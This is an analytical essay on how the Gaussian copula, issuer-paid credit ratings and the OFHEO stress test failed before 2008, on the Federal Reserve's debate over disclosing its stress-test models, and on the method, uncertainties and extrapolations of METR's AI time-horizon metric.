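The Morgan Stanley traders probably trusted the AAA rating, but people who worked with the formula, the Gaussian copula, were more sceptical. *A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) reports interviews with modellers at banks and hedge funds. Of the five who gave their opinion of the copula before the crisis, four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it, and the fifth admitted that it made extreme events too rare. Modellers commonly complained that they had to enter a different correlation for each layer of the same CDO to match market prices, even though every layer depended on the same pool.

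Banks used the standard model anyway, largely because other banks did. Traders wanted to count the expected profit from a ten-year deal immediately to raise that year's bonus. Accountants were more willing to allow this if the figure came from the standard model, and risk managers used the same model to check whether a trade was safe. A trader with a better model than the standard one could have appeared to be losing money for years. One modeller summed up its main purpose as "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss).

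These sceptics mostly dealt in CDOs of company debt. They lost money in the crisis, but not enough to make a large bank fail. The ruinous losses came from mortgage CDOs. Many banks did little modelling of these themselves and left the analysis to the rating agencies. When MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed mortgage CDOs which correlation model it had used, the person stared blankly.

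Li's formula gets too much of the blame in the popular story. The agencies mostly used a simpler version, and they did more damage by estimating defaults from good years and treating mortgage securities like company bonds. But the formula made those choices easy to overlook, because software given a correlation of 0.3 could turn a doubtful judgment into a precise-looking probability for any CDO a bank proposed.

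Some bankers knew the agencies' models well enough to exploit them. S&P's software was free to download, so a bank could check the likely rating of a CDO while designing it. Two interviewees had used computer programs to search for the highest-yielding securities that would still produce large AAA layers. High yields usually mean investors see high risk, so such a search tends to pick securities whose risk the rating model underestimates.

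The CDOs also displaced the investors most likely to object. Buyers of BBB mortgage layers used to have as much as a week to examine the loans, and they could demand changes to the pool. In 2005 and 2006, CDOs bought about 90% of new BBB layers, often with less than a day to check them. MacKenzie considers it plausible but unproven that this encouraged reckless lending.

### Payment by the issuer

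The banks and lenders that issued the securities also paid for the ratings. An issuer could compare what several agencies would offer and hire the most generous, a practice known as ratings shopping. (AI developers who choose their own auditors have a similar opportunity.)

In *Ratings Reform*, Coffee (2011) regards this conflict of interest as the main cause of inflated ratings. When agencies mostly rated company bonds, no client provided more than 1% of their business. Mortgage securities gave them a few very large clients. In 2007 six banks controlled more than half of the market and twelve controlled more than 80%, so a dissatisfied bank could take a lot of business elsewhere. A former managing director at Moody's testified that a manager could lose their job over even a small drop in market share. Meanwhile, the share of subprime loans with little or no proof of the borrower's income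 rose from 28.5% in 2001 to 50.8% in 2006, and Coffee says ratings did not change to reflect the added risk.

Investors did not always want stricter ratings. A rating analyst told MacKenzie of a conversation with investors about a complex product that another agency had rated AAA. The analyst thought it deserved BBB. The investors agreed, but still welcomed the AAA because it lowered the capital they had to hold.

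There is some direct evidence that rating standards slipped. MacKenzie cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on subprime and slightly safer mortgage securities. After adjusting for loan quality, it found that the portion rated below AAA shrank by about a fifth between mid-2005 and mid-2007. In a typical subprime security, that portion fell from roughly 24% to 19% of the total. Weaker standards could explain this, and internal emails released by a Senate committee show pressure over market share. But the change is small compared with the default rates, which for some grades were more than 300 times what S&P had assumed.

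In *Credit Rating Agencies*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, Mandel (2020) defends having issuers pay for their ratings. Mandel argues that most investors want ratings from at least two agencies, which makes shopping for a favorable rating less useful, and points out that securities rated higher in 2006 defaulted less often over the next ten years.

Neither point is very reassuring. S&P and Moody's each rated at least 85% of CDOs, but they assumed nearly the same correlation, so a second rating added little information. Ranking securities in the right order is also a weak test. The ratings in the table above are in perfect order, yet more than half of the BBB securities defaulted, while S&P had expected about one in 200 to default. The German banks' models also understated default risk and would have passed the same test.

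### Ratings after the market closed

In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) uses the collapse of the subprime market to test whether the pursuit of fees fully explains the generous ratings. If it did, ratings should have improved once there were no more fees to win. Lenders and banks issued $509 billion of subprime securities in 2006, $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and almost nothing after that. S&P had no new subprime business to gain from generous ratings, and its reputation was suffering badly.

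In April 2008 analysts at UBS examined 400 subprime securities that made up a set of market indices, and predicted that 292 would lose some of investors' money. S&P still rated 96 of those 292 as investment grade, including 24 as AAA. By July UBS was predicting that 257 securities in an enlarged group of 480 would lose everything, and all 257 eventually did. S&P rated 39 of them as investment grade at the time.

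Lucas, who helped produce the UBS forecasts, concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to judge credit risk. On this view, the fees did their harm earlier, by letting the agency make money for decades without being good at the work, so its skills declined.

The evidence strongly suggests that new fees were not the only reason ratings stayed high, but it does not prove incompetence. S&P had other reasons to delay downgrades. Downgrading a security meant admitting an error, and Coffee notes that investors dislike downgrades of securities they already own. The market prices that Lucas uses as a second measure were not fully reliable either. In July 2008, the cost of insuring the AAA securities last in line for repayment implied losses of between 11% and 56%. By 2013, subprime AAA securities as a whole had lost less than 1%. The comparison is rough, because the indices used for the insurance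 costs covered only certain deals from the worst years, but it suggests that an agency that simply followed the market could have been much too pessimistic about the safest layers.

The two diagnoses lead to different remedies. Coffee would consider having someone other than the issuer choose the rating agency, while the issuer still pays. Mandel objects that an agency assigned work at random has little reason to do it well. Lucas would instead make agencies earn part of their income by selling research to investors, who could stop buying it if it was poor.

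## The government stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac built its own risk model and earned nothing from a low estimate of risk, unlike banks that calculated their own VaR and rating agencies paid by the issuers whose securities they rated. Yet in June 2008, three months before the government took over both companies, the regulator reported that each had many billions of dollars more capital than the model required.

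Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders rather than lending to home buyers themselves. They pool the mortgages and, for a fee, guarantee investors in the pools against default. They also hold mortgages and mortgage securities as investments. In June 2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. Investors widely assumed that the government would stand behind the two companies' debts, which let them borrow cheaply.

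In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and told it to base a capital requirement on a stress test, a calculation of what would happen to each company in a specified severe scenario. OFHEO (1998) called its project "the next generation of capital regulation" because it would match capital to risk more closely than the rules for other financial firms. The rule took almost a decade to develop and took effect in 2002. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) recalls that economists thought well of the test. In a 2002 paper in Fannie Mae's own series, Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded that if the companies met the standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero".

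### From a scenario to required capital

The law required each company to hold enough capital to survive ten years of bad conditions, plus another 30% of that amount to cover failures of management and operations. OFHEO ran one scenario in which ten-year Treasury yields rose by 75% and another in which they fell by half, generally capping the change at six percentage points. Each company's requirement was based on the scenario that was worse for it.

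For credit losses, the law required OFHEO to find the worst regional experience on record. OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. In the test, house prices followed the same path as in the region around Texas from 1984 to 1993.

A statistical model then estimated how many borrowers would default each quarter, and how many would repay early:

P(default) = e^D / (1 + e^D + e^P)

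D and P are weighted sums of a loan's characteristics, with one set of weights for default and another for early repayment. The characteristics include the loan's age, its original size relative to the value of the house, and the chance that the borrower now owes more than the house is worth. House prices enter the model through this last characteristic. OFHEO estimated the weights, which are the model's parameters, from loans made between 1979 and 1997. The default weight was 0.233 for loans originally above 90% of the house's value and −1.150 for loans of 60% or less. Since few loans default in any quarter, a loan in the top group was about four times (e^(0.233 + 1.150)) as likely to default as an otherwise identical loan in the bottom group.

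OFHEO estimated the cost of each default and set it against the companies' income. Suppose a company guarantees $100 billion of loans and collects $1 billion in fees over the ten years. If 3% of the loans default and each default costs 30% of the balance, losses are $0.9 billion. The fees cover this, so the company needs no capital for this risk. If 9% default, losses are $2.7 billion, and the company needs $1.7 billion of capital, or about $2.2 billion with the extra 30%. Forecasting only a third of the defaults can therefore remove the whole requirement.

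### Results before the takeover

On the figures they reported at the time, both companies passed in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. OFHEO (2008) published the results for March, and its successor, the FHFA, published those for June:

| Billions of dollars | Capital held | Capital required by the stress test | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae, March 31, 2008 | 47.7 | 23.1 | 24.6 |
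| Fannie Mae, June 30, 2008 | 55.6 | 36.3 | 19.3 |
| Freddie Mac, March 31, 2008 | 42.2 | 26.1 | 16.1 |
| Freddie Mac, June 30, 2008 | 42.9 | 20.1 | 22.8 |

Freddie Mac's surplus grew by more than $6 billion in the last full quarter before the takeover. On July 10, *Statement of OFHEO Director James B. Lockhart* (2008) repeated that both companies were "adequately capitalized". On September 7 the government took control of them, and the Treasury eventually provided $187.5 billion.

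After the takeover, Lockhart, by then director of the FHFA, used a discretionary power to classify both companies as undercapitalized as of June 30, even though they had met every formal requirement on that date. His reasons included that their credit losses were worsening and that they could not raise money on normal terms. The law allowed the regulator to overrule the calculation, but Lockhart did so too late to make a difference.

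### How far the forecasts fell short

Frame, Gerardi and Willen, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Boston, rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. The companies' own loan records were not available, so the economists used a commercial database that identified which loans Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac held or guaranteed. The average size, interest rate and loan-to-value ratio of these loans were close to the official figures.

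They compared three versions of the model. One kept OFHEO's published parameters. Another used the same variables but re-estimated the parameters every quarter from the latest seven years of data. The third also included credit scores, how fully borrowers had documented their finances, local unemployment and county house prices.

To separate errors in the model from errors in the scenario, they first gave all three versions the house prices and interest rates that actually followed. Even with these figures, OFHEO's version predicted that only about 0.5% of loans would default within two years. The actual rate was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. Re-estimating the parameters cut the errors after 2006 by about half. Adding the extra variables improved the forecasts further, although the version that included them predicted too many defaults from 2008 onwards. Most of the improvement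 came from unemployment and county house prices, while credit scores and documentation made little difference.

OFHEO's parameters may have described borrowers reasonably well in 1999, but the agency never re-estimated them. When the model is re-estimated with data from 2001 to 2008, a loan for more than 90% of the house's value is 16 times as likely to default as one for 60% or less, rather than four times. OFHEO's original data covered a long period that included a regional housing bust, while many banks' VaR estimates in 2007 relied on a single calm year, but the longer history was not enough to keep OFHEO's model accurate. Even regular updating can detect a change in borrowers' behaviour only once some of them start to default, and the updated forecasts rose later than actual defaults did.

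Next, Frame and colleagues repeated the ten-year stress test for each quarter to find when estimated losses would have exceeded 0.45% of the loans. The law required at least that much capital for guarantees, whatever the result of the stress test.

| Version of the model | Losses exceed 0.45% in OFHEO's house-price scenario | Losses exceed 0.45% with actual prices after 2006 | Estimated loss in the third quarter of 2008, OFHEO's scenario |
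|---|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's parameters | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 0.51% |
| Parameters re-estimated | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year sooner | 1.70% |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables | Near the end of 2007 | Second half of 2006 | 3.70% |

Correcting either the old parameters or the mild scenario would have brought the warning forward by three quarters. Correcting both and adding the new variables would have given about two years' notice. Through 2006, re-estimating the parameters added one to three percentage points to the forecast of ten-year defaults. By the end of 2008, it added about six points. The harsher house-price scenario added about two points throughout.

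An earlier warning might not have saved the companies. OFHEO would have had to make them shrink, charge more or quickly raise a great deal of capital. Frame and colleagues point out that this could have tightened mortgage lending and worsened the crisis.

### The mild scenario and the missing loans

House prices fell by 11% from peak to trough in OFHEO's scenario, but by 18% in the crisis, a national decline with no precedent in the available price indices. Frame and colleagues do not think this alone discredits the test, since guarding against every conceivable disaster could cost more than it is worth. They do criticise the scenario's price path, because prices rose by 2% over the first ten quarters before they started to fall, and borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan.

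Hudson Institute's *Reform of the Housing Finance System* describes an earlier test by the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which used a harsher "Depression Scenario" borrowed from Moody's. In that scenario, house prices stayed flat for a year and then fell by 10% a year for four years, a total fall of about 34%. The department concluded that Fannie Mae could survive seven to eight years under these conditions. OFHEO had less freedom to choose such a scenario because the law tied the credit losses in its test to the regional benchmark.

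The test also covered only loans that the companies already held or guaranteed. More than half of their 30-year fixed-rate mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test at the end of 2005 could not have included them. Even the improved model implied that the companies could have survived with no capital if the same housing bust had come two years earlier, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave out future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative. But leaving them out amounted to assuming that the companies would take on no new loans, which was very optimistic because they were still buying mortgages.

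### A model that anyone could run

The 1992 law required OFHEO to publish the test in enough detail for anyone with the data to apply it, and to invite public comment on the rule. OFHEO printed every equation and parameter in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Its acting director, Mark Kinsey, told Congress in 1999, "The model can't be a black box." The companies needed to anticipate their capital requirements, and investors needed to be able to evaluate the test.

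Disclosure made the stress test hard to update, because a material change to an equation meant changing a federal rule. OFHEO had published proposals for the original rule in 1996 and 1999 and the final version in 2001. Frame and colleagues give disclosure as only one likely reason for the lack of updates. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial 2005 budget required that its director be replaced before it could receive the money. OFHEO therefore had good reason not to reopen the rule while both companies were passing the test.

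Publication also let the companies calculate in advance how a purchase would affect their requirement. OFHEO's model had no variable for credit scores, so it treated otherwise identical loans the same whether the borrower's score was good or bad. In *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013) argue that publication let the companies take on risks that the model captured poorly, and may have distracted them from developing better risk systems.

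The evidence that the companies exploited these gaps is fairly weak. Credit scores on their new loans fell only slightly during the boom. The stress test also usually required less capital than the simple legal minimum, so the companies had little to gain by lowering that requirement further, though careful planning could be one reason it stayed so low. The case for blaming disclosure is stronger for the unchanged parameters.

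Disclosure also has advantages. A regulator with a secret model can make mistakes that no outsider can find, and a company cannot properly challenge a requirement without knowing how the regulator calculated it. Frame and colleagues could test OFHEO's parameters because OFHEO had published them, but they did so after the companies had failed. Designers of AI benchmarks face a similar choice, since publishing a test's questions lets outsiders check the test but also lets developers train on the questions.

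### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

The Federal Reserve is now having the same argument about its stress tests of large banks. It first tested 19 banks in 2009, and since 2020 the results have helped set each bank's capital requirement. Banking groups sued in December 2024, objecting that they could not see or comment on important parts of the models. In October 2025 the Fed published detailed documentation of the models and proposed to invite comments every year.

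Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the change as a matter of due process and public accountability (Federal Reserve, 2025). Another Federal Reserve (2025) statement supporting the proposals said that openness would increase confidence in the test's fairness and that public comments would help improve the models.

Michael Barr, a governor who previously held Bowman's post, cast the only vote against. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, had already cited the failure of OFHEO's test as a warning that models can become rigid. He also described how some banks gamed the Fed's tests in the late 2010s. They bought cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test, which cut their projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, renewing the contracts would have been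 prohibitively expensive. The banks did this without full access to the models, so keeping the models secret is at best a partial defence against gaming.

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, expects the comments to be one-sided, because banks will object when a model overstates their risk and keep quiet when it understates it. If all banks plan around the same published model, they may also concentrate in the assets whose risk it understates. Barr would prefer to set capital through higher ordinary requirements instead of stress tests. The Fed could then change its models quickly and keep them private, though capital requirements would reflect each bank's particular risks less closely.

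In February 2026 the Fed froze banks' test-based capital buffers until 2027 while it worked on the reforms. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) called this the stagnation that disclosure was bound to cause. The banks' capital fell less in the June test than in any since 2020, but Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the results did not change their buffers.

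The Fed adopted the reforms on September 30 by a vote of six to one, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). The Fed will invite comments each year on the scenarios and on any material changes to the models. OFHEO had no such annual process, so the Fed's models need not become outdated as OFHEO's did, provided Fed staff can keep up with the reviews.

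From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's results over two years. The Fed estimates that this and the other changes will roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Averaging also slows the response to new danger, because if a bank's projected losses suddenly double, only half the increase will count towards its requirement in the first year.

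## The METR time-horizon curve

AI benchmark scores have no common unit, so a score of 60% on one benchmark can reflect less ability than 40% on another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed comparing models by how long their tasks take skilled people. It estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, and plots the results against release dates.

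The chart soon became influential. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". A Google DeepMind engineer wrote that the chart introduced many people to the idea that AI will be a big deal.

### From timed tasks to a trend

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It uses 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from a second to about 30 hours. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A task of about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.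 A computer program scores every attempt.

The researchers then timed people on the tasks. Most were outside professionals with about five years' experience on average. They worked with the same instructions and tools as the models and could earn bonuses for speed. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

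Each model attempted each task about eight times. Success became less likely as tasks got longer, and for each model the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the decline:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as t increases. The model has a 50% chance of success when t equals h. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with the longest horizon in the paper, had a 50% chance on 59-minute tasks and an 80% chance on tasks of about 15 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 1, which makes the odds of success roughly h divided by t. The model's chance on a four-hour task was therefore about 20%.

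The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. Models usually finish several times faster, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours. Nor does it mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

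Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means a constant doubling time, which they estimated at 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. They trust this slope more than any single model's horizon. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, they inflate every model's horizon by a similar proportion, and the slope barely changes.

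However, the slope depends on which years and tasks are included. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which had 228 tasks, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks had a slightly different range of difficulty.

| Tasks | Models released | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
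| Original 170 | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days |
| Original 170 | From 2023 | 165 days |
| Enlarged 228 | From 2023 | 131 days |
| Original 170 | From 2024 | 109 days |
| Enlarged 228 | From 2024 | 89 days |

Progress appears to have sped up around 2024. The research group Epoch AI tested this by fitting several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checking how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures, including METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

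### Running out of hard tasks

The enlarged set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. As models began to succeed at these longer tasks too, the models' time horizons became very hard to measure precisely.

The position of the curve depends on where a model starts to fail, and a model that rarely fails provides little evidence of where that is. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that each take people 12 hours, and that β is 1, so that its horizon is 12 hours multiplied by its odds of success. If it solves 10 tasks, its horizon is 12 hours, and solving one more would raise that only to 14.7. If it solves 18, the odds are nine to one and the horizon is 108 hours, but one fewer success would give 68 hours and one more would give 228. If it solves all 20, the data put no upper limit on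 its horizon.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. But Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and four of them reliably, which was strong evidence of progress whatever the exact horizon. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of about 13 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

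Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of roughly 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to the chart in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. The bottom of Mythos's interval is below the central estimate for Opus 4.6, but the ranking of the two models is more certain than either horizon because METR tested them on largely the same tasks and many of the errors affect both.

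### The November 2026 update

METR then built a harder set of tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Faisal (2026) described this in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* as about a full working week, although 27 hours is little more than three eight-hour days. Faisal also notes that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

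The new figure of 27 hours is lower than the old ones imply. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, doubling every 3.6 months would have brought the best models to about 68 hours by November. One possible reason is that the new tasks are harder for AI than older tasks of the same length. Another is that the 12-hour estimate was too high. Growth from 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, to 27 hours implies a doubling time of just under four months. Joining the two central estimates would suggest that doubling had slowed to about every eight months, but the evidence for this is very weak.

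METR also added tasks that call for judgment, on which models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff scored the evaluations and found none useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

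A plausible reason for the difference is that developers have improved models' coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning. This method rewards a model for successful attempts, and it works best when a program can check the answer. No program can quickly check whether someone has chosen a promising research direction. METR has too few judgment tasks to estimate a separate doubling time for them, so the 3.6-month figure leaves out much of the work that AI would have to do to automate AI research.

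### Extrapolating from 27 hours

If the horizon is 27 hours now and doubles every d months, it will be 27 × 2^(m/d) hours after m months. After a year, that is about 272 hours (nearly seven 40-hour weeks) at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, but only about 89 hours (a little over two weeks) at the older pace of seven months. The threefold difference comes entirely from the choice of trend.

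Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 hours. Counting from November 2026, models would reach that around September 2027 at the fast pace (nine or ten months) and in the middle of 2028 at the slow one (about 18 months). In 2025 the same researchers projected a date between late 2028 and early 2031. Even the slow pace now gives an earlier date, because growth since 2025 has been faster than the long-run trend.

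Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to correct for such surprises. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR reported 27 hours in November, close to the first forecast. The comparison is a little unfair, since the second guess was about tasks like those in the older set, but an expert forecaster seems to have made a large revision because of a noisy estimate for one model.

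Forecasters have to choose between a short and a long window of data, as banks did when they calculated VaR. The better choice depends on whether developers can keep finding improvements like the ones behind reasoning models, which the data do not establish.

### Whether the tasks resemble real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Much real work has none of these features. Kwa and colleagues rated most of their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation is novel or requires coordination in real time. The average was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered models' success rates by about eight percentage points, after allowing for task length.

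METR replies that messiness affects the level of the curve more than its slope. Between early 2023 and early 2025, success rates on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half. This is reasonable evidence against a plateau on METR's messier tasks, but it provides little evidence about work messier than any of them.

A model's time horizon also depends on how well the people timed for comparison know the code. METR gave some of its own software problems to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' results were in line with the contractors' times. At those ratios, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon corresponds to 3 to 12 minutes of work for someone who already knows the code.

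This makes the result of METR's 2025 trial less surprising. The trial compared how long experienced software developers took on real tasks with and without AI tools. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a web summary, reports that developers were 19% slower with the tools of early 2025, even though they thought the tools had made them faster. The result was a useful warning that rising benchmark scores need not mean faster work, but it is now out of date because the models of that time had time horizons of about an hour.

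Later data from METR (2026) suggest that AI now speeds developers up, but the size of the speedup is hard to measure. As the tools improved, it became harder to find a fair comparison without them. Developers can choose which tasks to submit to a trial, and if they hold back the ones they would hate to do without AI, the measured benefit will probably be too small. Many also run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how much time they spent on each task.

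AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own work, as OpenAI did in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A single time horizon doesn't show these differences. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from the group's own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

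In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the METR curve greatly overstates what models can do in practice. According to Faisal, Naam estimated the companies' internal time horizons at 80% success to be about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

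Those estimates are extrapolations from the Epoch Capabilities Index. A rough check against METR's measurements gives a smaller but still large gap. METR's 80% horizons have been about a fifth as long as its 50% horizons, so a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours might have an 80% horizon of five or six hours, about 20 times the OpenAI figure. If OpenAI measured tasks by the time its own experienced staff would need, the difference between contractors and maintainers could explain most of the gap. Some of the employees' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

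Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If this continues, it will seriously weaken METR's claim that messiness does not affect the slope, but four months at one company is not enough evidence to do so. There is already a strong case that METR's horizons overstate what AI can do in ordinary work, and METR largely agrees. In its guidance, METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, and warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs.

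### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The time a person needs to complete a task predicts AI success quite well. In the 2025 data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success rates between tasks. However, some tasks take people a long time because they are tedious rather than hard, and these may be easy for AI.

The link between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI is stronger at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both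 are tenfold increases.

In Time Horizon 1.1, the early versions of GPT-4 had horizons of about three and a half minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour. Models therefore crossed the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain part of the apparent acceleration around 2024. The easy stretch cannot explain the growth since then, because newer models have horizons well beyond 30 minutes.

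The human times are also uncertain. METR's method counts only successful attempts, which made up just 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks in the original study. If several people give up on a task and one fast worker finishes it, the recorded time will be too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failures raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which supports METR's greater trust in the slope.

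If the starting point is off by a factor of 2.3, an extrapolated date shifts by only about four months at the fast pace. The error affects the slope only if it differs between short and long tasks. Kwa and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for which other people had estimated how long humans would take. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. They think the estimates were too short for the easiest problems, which made the older models look weaker than they were. METR's own data may have a similar problem if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

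For very long tasks, hours may stop measuring difficulty. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a team could divide them up. Cotra points out that many large software projects can be divided in much the same way. One person debugging a program for an hour has to keep the whole problem in mind, but a project that lasts months usually consists of smaller jobs. If every long project divided cleanly, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size.

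Cotra doubts that dividing long projects into smaller tasks will fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. But agents have already written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The instructions for these tasks were unusually precise, and the agents' success would have been hard to predict from their measured horizons. So although models can do less in an unfamiliar office than a 27-hour horizon suggests, an extrapolated horizon of 272 hours could understate what they can do when someone specifies the work well.

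### The missing unit of capability

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to the curve's vertical axis. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or that one model was a bigger advance than another, require a scale on which each step is the same size. Temperature in degrees Celsius has such a scale, since the step from 10 to 11 is as large as the step from 20 to 21. The points on a mathematics test are not equal steps in ability. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but it doesn't follow that they are 50% better.

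An extra hour of time horizon does not necessarily represent the same gain in ability at every point on the curve. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 about 12. If every hour represented the same gain, the two and a half months between those models would have brought more progress than all of AI's history up to Opus 4.5. Taking logarithms avoids that absurd result but treats each doubling as an equal gain in ability, and there is no independent evidence for that either.

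The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen almost linearly, while time horizons have curved sharply upwards. Lewis argues that both show essentially the same trend on different scales. The index has no natural unit, because its steps depend on assuming that every benchmark has the same S-shaped relationship between ability and score. Designers also choose new tasks to suit the models available at the time. An acceleration that appears in both measures could therefore come from a change in the tests, which somewhat weakens Epoch AI's evidence.

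In its published defence of the exponential trend, METR argues that an exponential fits the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It adds that an S-curve is not yet useful, because growth has not slowed and the data cannot show where the ceiling would be. This is a good answer to critics who would fit a different curve to the same data, but it does not address Lewis's objection, which applies to any curve.

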